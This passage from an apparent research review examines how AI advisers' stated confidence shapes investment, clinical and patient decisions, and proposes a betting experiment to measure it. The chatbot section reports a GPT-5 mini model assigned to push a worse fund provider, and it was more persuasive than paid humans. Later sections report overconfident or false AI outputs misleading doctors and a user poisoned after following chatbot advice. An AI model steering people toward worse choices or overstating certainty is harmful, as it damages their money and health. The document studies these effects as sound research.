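People who hand over their investments differ from people who pick their own shares, so the crisis may simply have revealed who was already more nervous. But the result is what we would expect if advisers had calmed their clients without changing how well they understood the risk. Someone who sells after a crash takes the full loss and misses any recovery. If an adviser talks an investor into holding 50% in shares and the investor sells at the bottom, they may do worse than someone who holds 25% throughout. Studies that measure a stake only on the day of the advice cannot detect this.

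Germann and colleagues cite other evidence that supports this. Kostovetsky found that investors withdrew about 7% of a fund company's assets in the year after it announced a change of owner. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that clients who have been with an adviser for longer are more willing to take risks. The second finding does not prove that trust caused this willingness, because clients who dislike their adviser's recommendations tend to leave.

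### Robo-advisers and how much people hold in shares

Robo-advisers let researchers see how much risk people take with their own savings. Unlike a human adviser, the software has no personal relationship with the client. Its recommendations seldom include an estimate of how likely they are to be right.

In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) studied a service that a large French asset manager introduced into company savings plans in August 2017. Employees could ignore its recommendations. If a portfolio later drifted too far from the target, the service emailed the employee to suggest logging in and correcting it. By November 2018, about 190,000 employees had started signing up, but fewer than 15,000 had finished.

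Bianchi and Brière (2024) compared employees who adopted the service with those who began signing up and then declined. In the accepted manuscript of *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, they report that adopters' share in equities rose by about three percentage points, against an average of 22%. In an earlier draft, described in *robo advice lifts member contributions*, the rise was nearly nine points, or 55% of an average share of 15.7%. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the data or the method.

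A rise from 22% to 25% looks more like a small correction than excessive risk. By Merton's rule, with the excess return and variance used earlier, even 25% would suit only someone with a risk aversion above 6. Employees in the plans also had an average of 17 years left to invest. The increase may still have been wrong for some of them, such as those with debts, insecure jobs or plenty of shares outside the plan.

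Adopters also earned about 2.6 percentage points more a year after fees. Very little of this can have come from their larger share in equities, because three extra points at an excess return of 4% would add only about 0.1 points a year. Bianchi and Brière attribute around half of the gain to how employees adjusted their portfolios over time. When they assumed that expected returns were constant rather than varying with market conditions, the estimated gain in expected returns was only 0.5 to 1 point. Measuring only the change in risk would have missed most of the service's apparent benefit.

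The main weakness is that employees chose whether to sign up, and those who did may have been about to take more interest in their savings anyway. The employees who looked at the service but didn't sign up are a better comparison than people who never looked at it, but they had seen a recommendation and rejected it. One of the two researchers worked for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data.

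The emails provide somewhat better evidence, because they went out whenever a portfolio crossed a fixed limit. Bianchi and Brière worked out when the employees who had declined would have received one. In such a month, 10% of those employees adjusted their portfolios, and adopters were 29 percentage points more likely to do so. But adopters were less likely to follow the recommendations during the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020. Getting back to the target after share prices fall usually means buying shares, which probably felt most dangerous at those times.

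Clients of another French robo-adviser often chose more risk than the software recommended. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, analysed 4,645 contracts that clients signed over 105 days. The software recommended a risk profile from 2 (15% in shares) to 10 (100% in shares), which clients could accept or change. In 1,645 cases they chose a riskier profile, and in 448 a safer one. Of those who turned down profile 8, which has 70% in shares, nearly three-quarters chose profile 10.

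Reassurance from the software cannot explain these choices, since clients were overruling it. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that many had made up their minds before they arrived. Whether they took too much risk depends on how well the questionnaire measured their attitude to risk. By Merton's rule and the earlier figures, a portfolio with 70% in shares suits an investor with a risk aversion of about 2.2, while one entirely in shares suits an investor with about 1.6. A short questionnaire could miss a difference this small, though many clients may also have been overconfident.

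The study mainly tested whether explanations make people more likely to follow the advice. Randomly chosen clients saw a chart describing a typical person with their risk profile, including how long that person planned to invest and how willing they were to take risks. Of the clients who saw the chart, 55.3% accepted their profile, compared with 54.6% of those who did not. The sample is large enough to make an increase of more than about four percentage points unlikely. The chart also made no clear difference to how far clients moved from the recommendation.

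This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that a justification was essential for risky advice. But their adviser told people that they would earn more and recover their losses, while the chart gave no information about returns or the chance of a loss. A promise that a recommendation will work out may affect felt risk far more than an explanation of where it came from. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies also differ in their participants, their stakes and in other ways. The French trial is also limited because the researchers had not registered their plan in advance and, under a confidentiality agreement, could analyse only clients who went on to sign a contract.

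Research on robo-advisers can show how people respond to a recommended level of risk when their own savings depend on it, but not whether they would have taken more risk if the software had sounded more confident. An experiment could easily test this by keeping the recommended portfolio the same and varying only how confident the sentence introducing it sounds.

### A banker beside the AI

Some banks combine an AI system with a human adviser. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the human adviser makes a difference to customers of a large German savings bank. They trained a model to predict which personal loans borrowers would fail to repay. Then 27 of the bank's advisers assessed some of the loans, saw the model's risk ratings and made final recommendations.

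The researchers gave customers who visited a branch money that they could invest in ten of these loans. Customers first decided on their own, then saw advice and decided again. The advice included a risk rating for each loan, on a seven-step scale from extremely low to extremely high, and a recommendation on whether to invest. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive the model's advice, the joint advice of a banker and the model, or the same joint advice described as coming from a banker alone.

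Customers moved closer to the advice when a banker had taken part, especially for riskier loans, and they earned more as a result. The advice was equally accurate with or without the banker, and was right for seven of the ten loans. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference to customers. Yang and colleagues conclude from an online follow-up experiment that the banker's involvement worked mainly through emotional trust in the source rather than a belief that the advice was better.

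This fits the money doctors model, in which a trusted person makes a risky choice easier to bear. But customers who followed advice more closely did not necessarily take more risk, because some of the advice was not to invest. A banker might reassure an anxious customer into buying a risky loan or talk an eager one out of it. The conditions also differed in other ways. Customers who knew that AI was involved read a description of the model and its accuracy, while those who thought the advice came from a banker alone received no accuracy figure. The model's advice and the joint advice also differed on two of the ten loans, although the researchers allowed for this in their analysis.

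The model at the savings bank gave a rating and a recommendation without conversation. A chatbot can answer questions and respond to worries, so it may provide some of the reassurance customers otherwise get from a person. In a study by Merkle, participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

### Chatbots that steer investors

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), which cites Merkle's result, tested how far a chatbot can push people towards a good or a bad fund. Participants first split a regular income between an index fund and a savings account. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage of the final value.

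In the experiment, one provider left the investor with more money however the market moved. Suppose provider A charges $1 per purchase and 4% of the final balance, while provider B charges $3 and 2%. Someone who invests $50 a month keeps (50 − 1) × 0.96 = $47.04 of each payment with A, before any growth, and (50 − 3) × 0.98 = $46.06 with B. Growth multiplies both figures equally, so A is better in any market. For someone who invests $200 a month, B is better. These fees are illustrative, but the choice in the experiment had the same structure, so an investor's attitude to risk could not justify choosing the worse provider.

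Some participants decided without advice, and others talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to promote either the better provider or the worse one. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

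The chatbot was just as influential when participants knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. It was also more persuasive than ordinary people who earned a commission for persuading investors. When promoting the better provider, the bank's chatbot led 9.9 percentage points more participants to choose it than these people did. When promoting the worse provider, it led 13.6 points fewer to choose the better one. People who said they worked as financial advisers were more persuasive than the ordinary people but less persuasive than the chatbot.

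Greubel and colleagues searched the conversations for the reason. The chatbot wrote longer messages, but chatbot and human advisers used similar arguments and gave clear recommendations about equally often. GPT-5 mini rated how persuasive each conversation was and gave the chatbot's advice much higher scores, which accounted for a considerable part of the difference in success. But a model may give higher scores to text it wrote itself, so this is weak evidence about what persuaded people. The researchers did not vary how sure the chatbot sounded.

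The experiment also cannot show whether the chatbot would have changed how much risk people took, because participants had already fixed the amount they would invest. Those who followed the bad advice took the same market risk and paid more for it. In the money doctors model, an adviser can justify a fee by helping an anxious client hold more in shares, but participants here got no such benefit.

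A chatbot with no instructions to promote anything may do more good, as GPT-5.2 did in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, where it led nearly everyone to own shares. But the results also depended on what people asked, so someone who asks how to protect their savings may get very different advice from someone who asks how to grow them.

Real savers, unlike simulated ones, may need more reassurance before they first buy shares, and may lose their nerve when prices fall, as many of Weber and Dorn's investors did. If an assistant persuades them to invest by making the risk sound small, a crash will show them that it was wrong, and they may stop following its advice just when selling would cost them most. An assistant that warned them that their investment could at some point fall by a third would probably persuade fewer people to invest, but those who did might be more likely to stay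 invested.

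## Clinical decisions and the threshold for acting

Doctors often decide how much risk to take with a patient's health. They take a risk when they operate or prescribe a toxic drug, but also when they send someone home or settle on one diagnosis and stop looking for others. Too much confidence can therefore do harm through action or inaction. A doctor who is too sure that a lump is cancer may order unnecessary surgery, while one who is too sure that it is a cyst may leave a cancer to grow. Either doctor may skip a test that would have shown the mistake.

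### One percentage point at the threshold

General practitioners (GPs) in England can urgently refer a patient with possible cancer to a specialist, who sees them within about two weeks. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, sets the threshold for these referrals at a 3% risk of cancer. By the threshold formula, this means referring someone who has cancer does about 32 times as much good as a needless referral does harm.

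Suppose 1,000 patients have symptoms that carry a true cancer risk of 2.5%. If a tool estimates the risk at 2.5%, a GP who applies the threshold refers none of them. If it estimates 3.5%, the GP refers all 1,000, of whom 25 have cancer and 975 do not. If each needless referral counts as one unit of harm, the benefit is about 808 units and the harm is 975, so overestimating the risk by one percentage point causes a net harm of about 167 units.

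The opposite error can do more harm. If the true risk is 6% and the tool estimates 2.5%, the GP again refers nobody, 60 people with cancer wait longer for a diagnosis, and the net loss is 1,000 units.

With a threshold this low, even calibrated reassurance can mislead. If an assistant is 95% sure that a patient's bleeding comes from piles, and the other 5% is the chance of bowel cancer, the cancer risk is above 3% and the patient needs an urgent referral. A patient who is told "This is almost certainly piles" might stay at home instead, even though the statement is accurate.

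### What GPs do with a stated risk

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (2022), Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi gave 157 GPs written descriptions of 20 patients who might have bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and rated how likely they were to refer the patient. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could change both answers.

After seeing the algorithm's risk estimate, GPs became more or less inclined to refer in 26% of the 3,140 cases, but changed their decision about whether to refer in only 3%. The share of decisions that fitted the NICE threshold rose from 63% to 68%. The odds that GPs would change their inclination were about three times as high when the algorithm's estimate was higher than theirs as when it was lower.

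The GPs' risk estimates changed much more than their referral decisions. In the cases where GPs became less inclined to refer, their average risk estimate fell from 22.6% to 7.6% after they saw an algorithm's estimate, which averaged 3.5%. But 7.6% is still well above the 3% threshold, so a GP with that estimate still had good reason to refer. Few GPs seem to have had the threshold in mind, since only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it.

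GPs also have their own thresholds for referral. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, asked 200 GPs about nine patients each, and then about the GPs' own values. The best predictor of referral was how much a GP thought referrals benefit patients. GPs who considered a missed cancer much worse than a needless referral also referred more, and seeing the algorithm's estimate did not significantly weaken these influences. The same overstated risk could therefore lead one doctor to refer a patient without changing another doctor's decision.

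Both experiments used figures from an established risk calculator, so neither shows what GPs would do with an exaggerated one.

### Wrong advice about scans

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested false figures in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty trainee radiologists read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" given as a percentage. The figure a trainee saw was randomly chosen either to fit the experts' view of the case or to differ from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Trainees then classified the finding and chose between a biopsy, more imaging, an early follow-up scan and routine annual screening.

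Among the ten less experienced trainees, 77% of these choices were correct when the figure fit the case and 45% when it was false. Correct choices fell from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25 in the cancer cases and from 76% to 48% in the benign cases. The errors in the cancer cases are more dangerous because a falsely low figure can stop a patient from getting a biopsy. The choices of the ten advanced trainees barely changed. The less experienced group's correct classifications fell less than their correct choices, from 57% to 39%, so a study that recorded only the diagnosis would have understated the effect on patients.

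Nobody judged the cases without AI, so part of the gap may exist because figures that fit the case improved trainees' judgments, rather than because false figures made them worse. Each figure also came with a sentence of interpretation, which may have influenced trainees as much as the number did.

Researchers call the tendency to accept a computer's output over contrary evidence *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, and the AI sometimes marked a harmless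 feature. The table shows the share of correct answers in all three experiments.

| Task | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | right advice → wrong advice | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
| Managing written breast cases | right advice → wrong advice | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |
| Clearing healthy brain scans | no advice → false alarm | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |

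Experience helped in all three experiments, though the number of correct answers from very experienced mammogram readers still fell by almost half. Participants chose what to do next only in the experiment with written cases. In the other two they gave ratings, although a mammogram's rating largely determines whether a woman comes back for more tests.

A second reader might catch some of these errors, but not reliably if both see the same suggestion. If each reader is right only 20% of the time, as the least experienced radiologists were, both will be wrong in at least 60% of cases. A second reader who had not seen the suggestion would do much better.

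In *Do as AI say*, doctors often failed to reject wrong diagnostic advice whether they thought it came from an AI or from a colleague, so the problem may not be specific to computers. Doctors with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with the advice.

Clinicians can also make mistakes by resisting advice that is usually right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted 66% of the AI recommendations that contradicted them, and senior trainees accepted 84%. Across all clinicians, the final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's recommendation and 32% of those where they did not. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* resisted advice even more. They kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and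 the AI was wrong, but followed the AI only 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. Both studies measured diagnosis, not treatment.

### Does the AI's confidence become the doctor's?

Few medical experiments vary how confident the AI appears, and those that do mostly measure trust and diagnosis. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images. They first saw only an AI's diagnosis, and later also saw its probability. When that probability was below 90%, they trusted and agreed with the AI slightly less than when they saw none, and they took longer. When it was 90% or more, neither trust nor agreement rose significantly, although the paper's abstract reports that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

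One explanation for this asymmetry is that a diagnosis without a confidence level already sounds certain, so adding "95%" changes little, while "70%" serves as a warning. The study cannot confirm this, because everyone saw the conditions in the same order and the AI was probably more confident about easier images. The paper also reports that high confidence lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 1.5 percentage points, but that an 8.7-point drop with low confidence was not significant. These results are hard to reconcile, and one of them may be a misprint.

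Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses seems to follow the AI's only weakly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, their confidence averaged 7.82 when the system displayed high certainty and 7.69 when it displayed low certainty. The gap was already 0.07 when clinicians could not see the system's certainty, so displaying it added about 0.06 at most. Explaining the AI's reasoning had a larger effect, raising confidence by 12% compared with AI advice alone. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, neither marking the finding on the image nor attributing the advice to an AI had a strong effect on confidence.

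Studies differ on whether doctors feel less confident when AI misleads them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites two studies in which wrong advice lowered users' confidence in their decisions and one in which it did not. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were almost equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong, so their confidence was little help in spotting an error. The less experienced trainees who read the breast cases rated their confidence in false AI figures at 3 out of 5, while the advanced trainees rated theirs at 1. The trainees did not rate their confidence in their own choices.

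An AI can also make doctors more confident without changing their diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees sometimes changed only their confidence in a mammogram reading, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A study that measured only accuracy would show no effect, but a more confident doctor may decide that a further scan is unnecessary.

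### From confidence to the next test

That last step assumes that doctors order fewer tests when they feel sure, which research on doctors working without AI only partly supports. *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* cites earlier evidence that emergency doctors order more tests when they are uncertain. But in its own data, patients who received a vague diagnosis had used no more diagnostic resources than those who received a specific one. The link could still hold, because tests that doctors ordered out of doubt may have produced the specific diagnoses.

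Doctors' doubts are also a poor guide to when they need help. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, trainees in internal medicine wanted to consult another source in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy. An adviser that makes such doctors more confident may stop them from checking some wrong diagnoses, and an adviser that always makes them doubt themselves may lead them to check many correct ones.

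In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) measured what clinicians did after AI advice. The 121 participants assessed patients with sore throats from photographs and symptoms, then chose between antibiotics, a laboratory test and treating only the symptoms. They had the Centor score, a standard checklist that gives a probability of strep throat, for the first four patients, and an AI prediction of "positive" or "negative" with one of three kinds of supporting information for the next four.

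Clinicians identified only 10% of the infected patients when they used the checklist and about 61% when they used the AI. But the checklist had put those patients' risk at 11% to 17%. A clinician given that figure was right to think that the patient probably did not have strep throat, and might also have been right to order a test. Diagnostic accuracy alone is therefore a misleading way to compare advice given as a probability with advice given as a verdict.

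Clinicians requested more tests for uninfected patients with the AI, despite its flat "negative", than with the checklist. The rate was 30% with the checklist, 45% when they saw the AI's past performance and 51% when they saw which features of the throat had influenced it. In these two AI conditions, they also rated the AI slightly less trustworthy than the checklist, although they agreed with it more often. So a categorical verdict from an unfamiliar system can change a doctor's diagnosis even if the doctor still wants a test to confirm it. The comparison with the checklist is weak because the AI was always right in this experiment, and it always came second and with different patients. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review that includes this experiment, rates the evidence on referrals and tests as very low in certainty.

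Agreement between sources seems to raise doctors' confidence, as it did for people predicting incomes. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 32 doctors to choose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The doctors saw the results of a simulated clinical trial and then a simulated model's predictions for the individual patient. They were more confident when the two agreed than when they had seen only the trial. When the two conflicted, most moved towards the treatment the model's predictions supported, often before reading anything about the model's training or testing.

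Hussain and colleagues interpret this as a sign of automation bias. It could also have been sensible, because eight of the 12 patients were too ill to have qualified for the trial, so a prediction for the individual might have been a better guide than the trial. But in four of those eight cases, the model's training data contained no similar patients either. The researchers invented all the results, so there are no real outcomes to show which choice was right.

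### When results do not correct the AI

Doctors learn what happened to many of their patients, which should expose bad advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 105 doctors and a fictitious disease. Each doctor saw 60 patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

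Doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled "high" and 56% of those labelled "low". Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. The false labels became partly true because doctors withheld a useful drug from more of the patients labelled "low". At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled "high" would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 labelled "low". Doctors could notice the error only by comparing the treated patients in the two groups.

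In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Doctors gave it to 78% of the patients labelled "high" and 37% of those labelled "low". They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "high" group and 47 for the "low" group, when the correct rating was zero. Differences in treatment could not have affected recovery this time, so the labels must have influenced how doctors interpreted what they saw.

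Feedback worked much better in the weight-guessing game, because each true weight showed directly how far off the adviser had been. One patient's recovery proves nothing about a label, and even 60 patients are hard to compare from memory. The doctors also had no other knowledge of the disease, so it was reasonable for them to defer to the AI at first.

Repeated exposure to a tool can also move doctors' own estimates closer to the tool's. In the first GP experiment, the average gap between the GPs' initial risk estimates and the algorithm's narrowed from 17.3 percentage points in the first session to 15.7 in the second. This was an improvement because the algorithm was a good one, but GPs might learn an overconfident tool's errors in the same way.

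### Doctors with language models

Trials of language models have mostly compared doctors with and without access to one, so they cannot isolate the effect of confident wording. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The 2025 result suggests that these models can improve decisions as well as diagnoses, but an average score can hide cases in which a model's advice leads a doctor to abandon a good plan.

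In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors multiple-choice questions about skin disease, including questions about treatment. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. After seeing the model's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

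Citations were strongly associated with both kinds of change. When the model was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors who saw no support for the model's answer in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the wrong answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A citation can make a cautiously worded answer look certain. However, the doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, so some may have seen support because they were already starting to accept it. They were also answering exam questions rather than treating patients.

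Harm can be rare when the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). The AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so one in ten of its errors led to this harm. A less accurate system with the same influence on pathologists would do more harm, as would the same system in a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data.

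### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients also have a threshold for acting, such as when they decide whether to call an ambulance or wait until morning. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The answers were either right or wrong, and were worded either confidently or tentatively. Participants rated how confident each answer sounded, whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion.

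Accuracy had the largest effect on trust. Participants trusted wrong answers about two points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, though 36% of participants still judged a wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision to be accurate. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tone had little influence.

Their figures suggest that participants hardly noticed the intended tone. On average, participants rated how confident the answers sounded at about 5.4 out of 7 for right answers and about 4 for wrong ones, with almost no difference between the intended tones. People may have thought an answer sounded more confident when it seemed true to them. They were also more willing to follow wrong answers when the wording was tentative (3.7) than when it was confident (2.6), probably because of what the answers said. One confident answer claimed that "heartburn is never dangerous", which many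 people know is false, while a tentative one blamed a headache on eye strain or dehydration, which is plausible.

The study cannot show what would happen if the same wrong advice sounded more or less sure, because the researchers did not combine every tone with every level of accuracy for each complaint. Everyone also saw the answers in the same order, and no clinician checked which answers were right. Disclaimers were not a reliable safeguard. When an answer carried one, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% for a rash to 89% for heartburn.

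People sometimes act on such advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who needed hospital treatment for bromide poisoning after following advice on cutting down on salt. It also describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which participants were inclined to follow AI medical advice even when it was wrong. One case of poisoning doesn't show how often this happens, or whether a more hesitant answer would have prevented the poisoning.

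Advice may persuade people mainly by fitting what they already expect. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice somewhat more credible from a nurse than from an AI, but whether the advice was intuitive mattered more, especially when the risk was high. Someone who already blames a headache on tiredness may therefore need little persuasion to stay at home, and a hedged "it's probably eye strain" could delay care as much as a confident one. Testing this would require recording whether people went to a doctor, but these two surveys recorded only ratings and intentions.

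## Measuring what people do, not whether the answer was right

Suppose two models predict football results, and both are right 70% of the time. The first attaches 70% confidence to every prediction, and the second attaches 90%. They score the same on a test of accuracy. But a user who follows the Kelly rule at even odds stakes 40% of their money on each prediction from the first model and 80% on each from the second. The expected logarithmic growth of the user's money is about 8.2% per bet with the first model and −7.1% with the second. After 20 bets with the expected 14 wins, $1,000 becomes about $5,200 with the first model and $240 with the second.

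A test of calibration would reveal the difference, but how bad it looks depends on the formula. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as one if the tip was right and zero if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. The 70% model scores 0.21 and the 90% model scores 0.25, the same as a model that always gives 50%. Yet a Kelly user whose model always gives 50% never bets at even odds, so they lose nothing. The logarithmic score, which averages the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, better reflects a Kelly user's gains and losses. At even odds, a model's logarithmic score minus that of a model that always gives 50% equals the Kelly user's growth per bet.

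Even this score is calculated for a user who takes the model's number at face value and bets by formula. Real users more often see confidence expressed in words than in numbers, believe it to varying degrees, and bet erratically even when they know the odds. To find out how the extra 20 points of stated confidence affect them, researchers have to observe their decisions.

### Good answers, poor decisions

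A model's own score can be a poor guide to its users' decisions, as a medical study clearly shows. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

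| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

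Much of the information got lost in conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random.

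Stated confidence might matter most when users choose between the conditions a chatbot suggests. If the chatbot lists a harmless condition and a dangerous one in the same tone, it gives them little help in choosing. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but the researchers did not vary the models' tone, so this is only an anecdote.

The usual substitutes for human testing predicted these results poorly. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with those models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated users, played by another language model, were not much better predictors. When they scored ten percentage points higher on choosing the level of care, real people scored only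 two or three points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

The experiment took place in 2024, and current models are far stronger. They may also be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages in the table are probably out of date. Participants had nothing at stake, because the illnesses were imaginary and everyone got the same £2.25. Still, the study establishes that people can make poor decisions when using a model that scores well on tests, and that tests without human participants can miss this.

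### An experiment on confidence and stakes

An experiment on confidence transfer needs to vary how sure an AI sounds and let people choose how much to risk. The football example suggests one way to do this.

The researchers use a large set of old matches in which the favourite won 70% of the time, and hide the teams' names so that nobody can look up the results. In each round, a participant gets $10 and reads a short description of a match. They can stake any part of the money on the favourite and keep the rest. The AI always picks the favourite. The researchers randomly assign participants to four groups, which differ only in how the AI presents its answer.

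| Group | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| No advice | the description of the match |
| Bare tip | the description and the AI's pick |
| 70% | the same pick, with 70% confidence |
| 90% | the same pick, with 90% confidence |

Comparing the 70% and 90% groups isolates the effect of stated confidence. Comparing the bare tip with no advice shows the combined effect of getting a recommendation and having help. The bare tip also helps show whether an answer without a confidence level already sounds certain, which the breast-ultrasound experiment left open. If it does, people who get the bare tip should bet about as much as those who see 90%. To test the assistance effect separately, the researchers could add a group who believe an AI is helping them but get no tip.

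In each round, participants say how likely they think the favourite is to win, decide whether to bet, and choose how much. At the end, the researchers pick one round at random and pay out its result in real money. This keeps the cost down and stops people from betting more in later rounds just because they won earlier ones.

The researchers then need each person's warranted stake, which is the amount that person bets when they know the true chance is 70%. The simplest way to measure it is to include some rounds with no adviser, in which the screen states that chance. Since people's bets vary a lot even at known odds, the researchers should average each person's bets over several of these rounds, with some before the advice and some after.

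Suppose people bet $4 on average when they know the chance is 70%, $3 when the AI says it is 70% sure, and $6 when it says it is 90% sure. The higher stated confidence raises the average bet by $3. The first $1 corrects a bet that was too small, and the other $2 is amplification.

At even odds, someone who bets $6 instead of $4 on a 70% chance earns more on average, so measuring harm by earnings alone would make exaggeration look helpful. The game therefore needs some bad bets too. In half the rounds, a winning $1 bet could pay only 25 cents, which is fair if the chance of winning is 80%. Anyone who believes the chance is 90% expects to gain 12.5 cents per dollar, but at the true 70% they lose 12.5 cents per dollar on average. The warranted stake is then zero for everyone except people who enjoy risk for its own sake, and a $6 bet has an excess loss of 75 cents. For the good bets, the researchers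 can calculate excess loss as lost growth, as in the Kelly example, or as lost value given the participant's own attitude to risk.

Finally, everyone plays another 20 rounds, and a randomly chosen half of each group sees the result after every match. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would have only about a 1% chance of making six or more mistakes in 20 matches, so participants who notice the expected six mistakes will have good reason to doubt the 90% figure. If their stakes stay high anyway, feedback is a weaker safeguard than the weight-guessing game suggests.

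### Two quantities and a sample size

Experiments with different games and different levels of confidence are easier to compare if researchers report two quantities. The *confidence response* is the change in people's own confidence for each point of stated confidence. The *stake response* is the change in their stake for each point of stated confidence. With groups at 70% and 90%, these are:

confidence response = (own confidence at 90% − own confidence at 70%) / 20

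stake response = (stake at 90% − stake at 70%) / 20

If the AI states 70% confidence to one group and 90% to the other, and people's own confidence averages 66% and 76%, the confidence response is 10 points divided by 20, or 0.5. Someone who adopted the AI's number would have a confidence response of 1. If the average stakes are $4.00 and $4.50, the stake response is 2.5 cents per point. Someone with $10 who bet by the Kelly criterion at even odds, using the AI's number as the probability of winning, would stake $4 and $8, a stake response of 20 cents per point.

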